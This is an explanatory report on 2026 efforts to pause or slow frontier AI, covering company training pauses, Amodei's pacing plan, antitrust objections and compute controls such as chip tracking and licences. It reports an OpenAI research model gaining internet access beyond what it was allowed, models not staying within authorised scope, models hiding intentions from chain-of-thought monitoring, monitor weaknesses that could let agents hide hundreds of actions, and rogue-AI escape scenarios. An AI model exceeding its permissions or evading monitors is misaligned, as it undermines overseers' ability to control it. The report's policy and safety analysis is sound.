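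Detection depends partly on reading a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before acting. Research by Anthropic and others has found that this text does not always reflect a model's actual motives (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in it. OpenAI began rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

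Anthropic had less severe incidents of its own. On 31 August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Each environment is a set of simulated tasks and tools that a model practises on.

### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. An automated shutdown reportedly failed, and staff stopped the run by hand after more than two hours. OpenAI could still stop its own run, but much more slowly than planned under the August procedure.

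OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. This pause was much broader than the one in August, which had covered one kind of training, but it lasted only 11 days. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI made repairs and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. In November it announced Control Room, the 35-second switch for research jobs.

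Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence, but a more capable or persistent agent might still find a harder route.

An employee of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to METR. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified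 the repairs. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision did not in itself prevent OpenAI from using the model internally or training a successor.

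### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic announced its most significant training delay on 30 November, moving the pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a large language model, in which the model learns its basic abilities from a vast dataset. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay did not follow an incident. Anthropic wanted time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

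*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improved. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more, including some of its most senior capabilities leads. The staff moves may matter more than the six-week delay, because a company can catch up on a delayed run more easily if its best researchers have spent the time preparing for it.

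According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continued during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also kept selling its existing models and had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

The table compares the pauses that affected training or research.

| Pause | What stopped | What was outside it | Basis for restarting |
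|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July intrusion | Frontier models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet | Other research jobs | Staff reviewed each type of job |
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release; the largest planned run until 28 August | Smaller runs and evaluations | Tighter security and more evidence of alignment |
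| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Other training | Anthropic's own judgment |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use involving the most capable models | Work on less capable models | Repairs and tests of containment |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of the next generation | Smaller-scale research, existing products | Anthropic's satisfaction with security and alignment |

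### Why one company's pause is not a halt

Rivals kept working during these pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models in September. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before Anthropic announced its own delay. No two leading companies are known to have paused broadly at the same time.

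A company that pauses can lose much of its lead. If Anthropic's nearest rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would halve Anthropic's lead. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had already held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. This is some evidence that a developer will sacrifice a commercial advantage for safety, at least when it is ahead of its rivals.

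The company also chooses the scope of its pause. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, most of the freed computing power went to other models. Nobody outside the company could require it to stop those models too, or to extend a pause that ended too early. A company can easily correct an overly strict pause by resuming, but there is no comparable remedy if it wrongly decides to continue.

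Outsiders also struggle to confirm that a pause has happened. Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. The best public evidence is Anthropic's own statement, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that the company postponed something. But outsiders cannot use the prospectus to check the dates or the work done in the meantime.

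In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Since 19 November the company has had public shareholders, who may be less patient with the next delay. Its shares rose by about 7% on the day of the announcement, but an index provider was also adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which required some funds to buy it.

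Anthropic has a new waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify.

The effect of this rule depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose it lets researchers work 10% faster than the old one. Two weeks of work with the old model would take 12.7 days with the new one, so the rule would delay them by about 1.3 days. If the new model doubled their speed, the delay would be a week. The rule would therefore have little effect on ordinary progress and would matter more as AI took over more of the research, which is what Anthropic is most worried about.

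### Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier

In his September essay, Amodei tries to address the problems of competition and verification together. His phrase "pacing the frontier" is also the name of an open letter from AI company employees, which the essay links to. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He says explicitly that he does not mean halting training or technical progress.

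He gives two reasons for acting now. AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors, which could advance faster than people can learn to understand and control them. The Hugging Face incident also convinced him that a more capable swarm with similar faults could cause catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That timeline is his own estimate, and the July incident does not show how quickly agents will acquire that ability.

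Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can now study models that deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks. He believes an extra year or two of alignment research, before models reach critical capability levels, could greatly reduce the risk. The pauses of 2026 were short by comparison, since a six-week delay is about 12% of a year.

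The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

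Embedded evaluators are the most developed part of the plan. They have a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that they could check a company's claims "at the level of nuts and bolts". An evaluator with that access could confirm that a training run had stopped and see whether the company had moved the machines to another project.

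Anthropic committed to this step on its own and has begun working with evaluators, and the White House accord of 29 September encourages similar arrangements. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have not provided the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. METR has published useful outside work, including reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but those reviews assessed the company's claims about risk, not whether a training run had stopped. Even with full access, evaluators under Amodei's plan would verify and report but have no power to order a pause.

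### Support and objections

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei that the industry should pace frontier development and promised to adopt embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither response endorsed the whole plan and that xAI had raised $20 billion to accelerate its work.

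Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but the Hugging Face intrusion came from a model that OpenAI had not released to the public.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can hold back a product without an industry agreement. It is weaker evidence of what happens when a company misses a problem, or finds one and fears losing ground to a rival.

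Other critics think that Amodei asks for too little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they could not. The blogger thezvi replies that Amodei does not explain why he thinks safe development is possible or how he would recognise that he was wrong. thezvi also asks him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country and company. His answer would be informative because such a pause would remove the concern about authoritarian states.

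### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law may prevent developers from agreeing to slow down together, even if each would do so provided that its rivals did. Each company may decide independently to pause, but the law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, so a joint promise to delay new models could look like a cartel. Amodei therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety.

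Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the regulation could keep new competitors out. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

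Ferguson's concern fits his view of the market. *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that in August he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and cited near-weekly releases as a sign of its health. By that measure, a slowdown that made releases less frequent would look like a decline in competition.

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI developer, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Smaller developers' objections are self-interested, as are the large companies' requests, but there is a real risk that the leading developers would agree on a pace that suited them and present it as a safety measure.

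It is also unclear how much of a waiver the companies need. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Several antitrust experts pointed to an earlier government statement that companies may share cybersecurity information. These points support joint work on security flaws and testing methods, but companies would have much less protection if they agreed to postpone training, the part of Amodei's plan that would slow development.

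A lawsuit reported on 21 September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the current name of Musk's AI company) of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Whatever its merits, the suit may make company lawyers reluctant to approve even cautious talks about timing.

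A law that applied the same limits to every developer would avoid much of this problem, because the companies would be following a statute rather than an agreement with one another. In his second essay, Amodei asks Congress for such a law. Tech Trenches reports that he wants every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. On the same assumptions as before, a 90-day wait would delay researchers by about eight days if the new model made them 10% faster, and by 45 days if it doubled their speed. Rivals in the United States would face the same wait, and the government, rather than each company, would decide when it ended.

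## Control through data centres, chips and computing power

A mandatory wait between models works only if someone can check that developers are waiting. Outsiders can't easily watch code or ideas, but frontier training also takes thousands of machines and a lot of electricity. Governments can find the machines, count them and cut off what they need, so many proposals for a halt start with hardware.

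### Cutting power and network links

Cutting the electricity to a data centre stops every chip, so all training and inference at the site stops. Cutting only the network links blocks customers' access and prevents an agent running there from reaching other companies' computers, but a training run can continue if its data is on site.

Neither step destroys a model. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model because hardware often fails during a long run. If a developer saves a copy every hour, a power cut erases at most about an hour of training, and the run can resume from the last copy when the power returns. If another site has a copy and spare chips, the run can resume there sooner.

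Data centres also have batteries and generators for when the grid fails, so anyone trying to stop one from outside would have to cut off its fuel as well as its grid power. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two members of MIRI, estimates that 10,000 of the most advanced chips would need about one tank truck of diesel a day, and 200,000 would need 20. Police could stop the deliveries, but it would be much quicker to order the operator's own staff to switch off the machines.

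A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires large new electricity users, including data centres, to have equipment that lets their utility disconnect them in a grid emergency. Disconnection is meant for power shortages and does not depend on what the computers are doing. In August 2026 the governor paused new grid connections but exempted sites that supply their own power. A utility cannot switch off these sites, although they put less strain on the grid.

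A federal permitting law that President Trump signed in December may increase the number of data centres that generate their own power. According to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*, regulators will require new data centres either to have plans to pay for any extra electricity demand or to build their own power sources. Each data centre that builds its own supply makes cutting off grid power less useful as a way of stopping AI.

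Cutting the power at a cloud company's site would also shut down any machines that hospitals and banks rent there. ControlAI proposes practice shutdowns of all advanced AI services, lasting perhaps five minutes every six months. These would show which customers cannot cope without AI, although five minutes would reveal little about an outage lasting weeks.

To halt development this way, governments would have to cut off every large site in the world at about the same time and keep them all off.

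### If an AI system has already spread

Cutting power also requires officials to know which buildings to target. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice against a system that has escaped human control, spread around the world and become a catastrophic threat.

One way to disable data centres would be to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 detonations. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive an attack that wrecked the power grids people depend on. Other nuclear powers could also mistake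 the attack for a first strike and retaliate.

Another option is to shut down the internet, which would make it harder for an AI system to copy itself and coordinate its copies. The easiest target is probably the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its root servers, nine of them headquartered in the United States. If the root servers were shut down, most lookups would still work for about a day because other servers store copies of the records, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

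The third measure is to release specialised AI tools that would hunt down the system or use up the computing power it needs. These tools do not exist yet, and they might escape control themselves.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. He did not assess power cuts to data centres because their effects are local, but he suggests that authorities might prefer them if they could identify the right sites. All these measures are meant for a model that already exists. Using them to stop training would be far too destructive, which is one reason to look for control earlier, in the supply of chips.

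### Why chips look like the best point of control

Frontier training depends on algorithms, data, skilled people and chips. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, and people can move to another country. Chips are easier to control because they can be detected and counted, and people can be denied access to them.

Large clusters are detectable because, besides using so much power, they give off heat that satellites can pick up. Chips are excludable because a seller can keep them from a buyer, and two companies can't use the same chip at full speed at the same time. And because they are countable, anyone who knows how many a developer has can estimate the most computation it could have done:

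total FLOP = number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × seconds

With 100,000 H100s, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, a run of 116 days comes to about 10^27 FLOP.

Only a few companies, including Nvidia, design such chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced semiconductors, including chips for other purposes, at over 90% as of 2023. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. Each machine weighs about 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate this supply chain.

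If TSMC or ASML stopped work, most production of new AI chips would eventually stop. But TSMC is in Taiwan and ASML is in the Netherlands, so the American government needs other governments' help to control the whole supply chain. The Match Act, a bill before Congress, would have American officials negotiate with allies over sales of chip-making equipment to China and then impose controls on foreign companies, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, which gives the Dutch government a reason to resist.

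### The chips already in place

Stopping sales does not affect chips that developers already have. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete the 116-day run above without any new chips. The stock would also shrink slowly. If, for illustration, one in ten working chips failed each year, 59% would still be working after five years.

A supply cut-off would still limit growth, which matters because developers rely on ever larger amounts of computing power. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* cites forecasts that the world's AI computing power will grow a hundredfold between 2025 and 2030. Stopping production during that period would prevent the rest of that growth.

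The original version of the Match Act would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in Chinese factories. Eastland reports that the current version only requires them to get American permission first.

The table compares the main ways to control chips, including some that exist only as proposals. Its readiness column partly follows the grades in *Technical Requirements*.

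| Mechanism | Who would operate it | Readiness | Security and privacy costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce Department, customs officers, allied governments | In use | Checks on buyers and their customers |
| Registers and location checks | Chip makers, data-centre owners, inspectors | Shipment records and software checks available; tamper-resistant hardware still undeveloped | Owners disclose where their machines are; hackers gain a new target |
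| Renewable operating licences | Whoever can sign the licences | Similar technology exists but needs hardening | A stolen signing key or a hostile issuer could disable chips |
| Limits on training size | A regulator, with data-centre inspectors | Easy to set; hard to enforce inside the chip | Inspectors may learn what customers are running |
| Compute Pause Button | Several governments and companies | Some parts available | The costs of every mechanism it includes |

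### Export controls and smuggling

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which sent Anthropic the June letter, decides which chips companies may export and to whom. Its policy has shifted several times. The Trump administration decided to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line, in return for a 25% payment to the US government. By late 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped those sales.

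In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for firmer rules in the AI Overwatch Act. The bill would require export licences for chips above one performance level and ban the sale of chips above a higher level to countries of concern. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) notes that the bill would also let Congress block a licence by joint resolution. That would be an outside check on the Commerce Department, but only against licences that were too generous. The December version would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

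Smuggling weakens these controls, but its exact scale is unknown. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) estimated that tens of thousands of chips got past the controls each year. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, reports have identified at least eight Chinese networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. At about $30,000 per H100, eight purchases of $100 million would buy some 27,000 chips, which in a single cluster could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about six weeks. This calculation is rough because smugglers probably charge more than the normal price and may scatter the chips among many buyers.

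Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. A November 2025 case involved alleged shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. Buyers can also deceive a manufacturer. CSIS describes allegations that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC.

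The Bureau has few people to investigate such schemes. It has a single export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia, according to Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines resulting from their information. This could be a cheap way to find smugglers, because employees of the companies involved are the most likely to know about a false shipment.

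A Chinese developer can also rent chips in another country instead of smuggling them. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that serves customers in countries where Nvidia may not sell them. The rule depends on data centre operators knowing who their customers are, which a front company can conceal.

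Even perfect export controls would not halt frontier development, because they slow foreign developers but leave American ones free to train. They may also help American developers by leaving more chips for the domestic market.

### Registers and location checks

A chip register records who owns each chip and where it is. Manufacturers already know their first buyers, so a register would be fairly easy to start, but it goes out of date when a buyer resells or moves chips. Location checks could show when this has happened.

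Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one way to check where a chip is. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip must be within 100 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up. A chip in Shanghai therefore can't appear to be in Kuala Lumpur unless someone has stolen its secret key and put the key in a device there.

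Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s. CSET estimates that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify a country but might not distinguish Singapore from the nearest part of Malaysia.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require non-American "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the requirement is part of Nvidia's wider effort to comply better with export controls. A program on each server collects data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia, and customers can use the results to prove to American officials where their hardware is. On the two newest generations of chips,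 the software can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, but each of the largest data centres holds several hundred thousand. Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not said what will happen to customers who refuse. Even if a chip is where its owner says it is, a banned developer can still use it over the internet.

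The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of tracking. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. The department could choose location checks, on-site audits or another method. According to Eastland's unnamed sources, congressional leaders had approved adding the Act to the annual defence bill by early December, along with the AI Overwatch and Match Acts. Congress still had to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

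Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal background, points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be unannounced. An owner who knew the date could bring chips back for the count and remove them afterwards. Commerce could presumably fix this in its rules by requiring audits at short notice.

The chip industry's main trade group called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not confirm his account, but the company's November announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible.

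Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* warns that a system for tracking chips' locations would give hackers a new target. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software checks are easier to fake than tamper-resistant hardware, but argues that the checks would still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. The arguments are compatible, since a system that hackers sometimes defeat can still make large-scale smuggling more expensive.

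Foreign customers may also dislike reporting to an American company or government. ITI, a technology industry group, argues in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a tracking mandate would raise privacy concerns and push customers towards other suppliers. ITI's members have an interest in fewer rules, but if customers switched, the United States would lose sales and the ability to track the chips those customers use.

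Tracking alone does not stop a chip from running, and the Act's supporters stress that it would not lead to remote shutdowns. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the passage it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring them. Commerce therefore couldn't use the Act to demand a remote shutdown mechanism, though a company could presumably still add one voluntarily.

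### Chips that need a licence to run

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that work only with valid authorisation. According to Axios, the think tank says versions of the technology exist but would need more protection against sophisticated attacks.

Such a licence could work without a constant internet connection. The issuer signs a short digital message that allows a particular chip to run for, say, 30 days. The chip checks the signature against a key in its hardware and stops when the permission runs out. The issuer can shut the chip down by not sending a new message.

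The length of the licences determines how fast chips stop running after the issuer stops renewing them. If each licence lasts 30 days and renewal dates are spread evenly, about 77% of the chips would still be running after a week, and all of them would stop only after 30 days. One-day licences would stop them all within a day, but a technical failure at the issuer could then disable data centres around the world just as quickly. Data-centre operators would presumably press for longer licences.

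A renewable licence comes closer to a single decisive control than anything else in this field. If every advanced chip needed one to run, a single issuer could stop training and inference worldwide by refusing to renew it, even on chips that had left the factory years before. A developer could not avoid this by moving abroad, because its chips would still need licences from the same issuer.

But this works only for chips built with the mechanism, and the think tank says countries would have to coordinate to ensure all cutting-edge chips have it. A country that can make its own advanced chips could refuse. Older chips would also keep running. If the world's computing power grew tenfold in two years, chips from before the change would make up only a tenth of the total, but they could still train today's frontier models as well as they can now.

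The issuer would also have extraordinary power, which a government could use to disable a rival's economy. A thief who stole the signing key could renew licences that the issuer wanted to end. If the system also allowed remote cancellation, a hacker might be able to shut down hospitals and power companies that run AI on these chips. Nvidia has campaigned against such mechanisms under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Although Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, customers outside the United States have good reason to share it.

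Splitting the signing key among several governments would reduce this danger. If any three of five governments could renew a licence together, a halt would require three to refuse, which would make both abuse and a justified halt harder. If renewal needed all five, any one of them could stop every licensed chip, perhaps to gain leverage in a trade dispute.

### Limits on training size and the Compute Pause Button

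A regulator can also leave the chips running and limit how much computation goes into any one model. ControlAI claims that a cap would leave 99% of useful AI development unaffected. It gives no calculation for this figure, but a limit near the frontier would affect few developers.

A limit on the computation used to train a model is difficult to enforce inside a chip. A training run of 10^27 FLOP spread over 100,000 chips for 116 days takes 10^22 FLOP on each. A chip used to answer customers' questions for the same period may do as many operations. A counter on each chip therefore can't show whether the chips worked on one huge model or thousands of small jobs. Regulators would also need to know how the chips were connected, or to inspect the work itself, and inspection could expose customers' data and developers' methods.

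Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, combine several of these ideas in what they call a Compute Pause Button. One of the authors, Joep Meindertsma, is affiliated with PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in frontier development. Their plan has three parts:

- **Changes to the hardware.** Chips would stop at a set number of operations, need licences, or work only in small groups so that nobody could assemble them into a large cluster.
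- **Tracking.** Officials would follow chips and key components through the supply chain, while cloud companies would check their customers' identities.
- **Law.** Governments would control exports and limit how many chips manufacturers could produce.

The paper compares these parts to the legs of a tripod and warns that removing any one would probably bring the system down. Governments would also have to write the rules, enforce them and verify compliance at each stage. Like MIRI's Off Switch, the "button" would therefore be a large set of institutions and controls. The paper acknowledges that the political will is missing and that some of the hardware does not exist yet.

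Timing would be as difficult here as under MIRI's draft treaty. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two thresholds that regulatory proposals often use to trigger extra scrutiny: a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second and a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Such a cluster would complete such a run in about 28 hours, so inspectors would have to be in place before the run began.

### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

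Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If an ability needs C₀ FLOP today and efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, then after t years it needs

C₀ / r^t.

The table applies this to an ability that now needs 10^27 FLOP, the threshold in one proposal for licensing frontier AI. The last column shows how long it would take for that requirement to fall below 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling on new training runs in MIRI's draft treaty.

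| Yearly improvement | FLOP needed after three years | Time that would take on 1,000 H100s | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^27 | 32 years | Never |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^25 | 14 months | 6.3 |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^24 | 54 days | 3.9 |
| Sixteenfold | 2.4 × 10^23 | 3 days | 2.5 |

The threefold rate is close to a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, who studied language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Their 95% confidence interval was five to 14 months, or about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. They measured how well models predicted text, so the rate for an ability such as hacking could be quite different. The estimate also leaves out most of the gains from training after the first stage.

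The sixfold and sixteenfold rates are assumptions for comparison. The sixfold rate is just above the top of Ho and colleagues' range. The sixteenfold rate would be far faster than anything in their results, but it might become possible if AI systems took over much of the research. After three years, the requirement would be more than 150 times smaller at the fastest rate in the table than at the slowest, so a regulator choosing a limit today cannot know how long that limit will remain useful.

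Better chips would also weaken a limit on hardware. If a new chip were twice as fast, a rule that exempted small clusters by number of chips would exempt twice as much computing power. Regulators can avoid this by counting total performance, as MIRI's draft does with its "H100-equivalents". This does not account for better algorithms, which increase what a model can do with the same number of operations.

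### Lowering the limit and restricting research

Defenders of training limits reply that governments can lower them. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel do this regularly, and point to the EU's AI Act, under which the European Commission can update its thresholds without full parliamentary approval. The panel would use a broad set of tests to measure how much computation models need for a given level of performance. When a developer matched an earlier model with less computation, the panel would lower the limit.

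This is better than leaving the limit alone, but the panel would always be somewhat late, because it would learn about an improvement only after someone had used it to train a model. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise, and a margin would also help with the delay. At a threefold annual rate of improvement, a panel that met once a year would need to set the limit at no more than a third of what current evidence justified to stay safe until its next meeting. A limit that low would block some harmless projects.

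Each reduction would also bring more people under the rules. A limit of 10^27 FLOP applies only to developers with enormous data centres. After three years at the sixteenfold rate, the equivalent limit would be low enough for 16 H100s to reach in about six months. Many universities and small companies could afford that, so enforcing the limit would mean inspecting thousands of organisations, most of which have no interest in frontier AI.

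The alternative is to slow the improvement itself by restricting research, as MIRI's draft treaty would. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that this is feasible because relatively few people have the skills to make important advances in algorithms. It estimates that there are hundreds or low thousands of them, based on the staff of leading AI companies, but concedes that a conservative estimate could be much higher because the world has tens of millions of software engineers. Besides a legal ban, it suggests a voluntary one, like the one biologists adopted in 1975 for some genetic experiments. Governments could also pay researchers to work on something else, much as the United States did with former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

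Most researchers would probably obey a legal ban on research into more efficient algorithms, and progress would slow. But such algorithms also make AI cheaper and reduce its electricity use, so a ban would sacrifice these benefits. Officials would need to decide in advance which ideas were dangerous, although a method's importance often becomes clear only after others have tried it. To catch the few who ignored the law, they might have to monitor researchers' computers and private conversations, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips in a warehouse.

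Such a ban would also become harder to enforce as AI systems learned to do the research themselves. Governments can threaten a scientist with prison, but to stop an AI system they would have to control every copy of the model and the chips it could run on.

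## Openly released models and developers abroad

A company controls every copy of a model it hosts, so a government can order it to switch the model off, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June. The developer of an open-weight model can't tell who has the weights, and anyone who has them can alter the model, rename it and run it in another country.

Andrellos Mitchell, a lawyer and policy analyst, argues in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* that a switch assumes "a central point of control that AI deployment does not have". This fairly describes open-weight models but is too sweeping for hosted ones, as the June order showed.

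### What it would take to withdraw GLM-5.2

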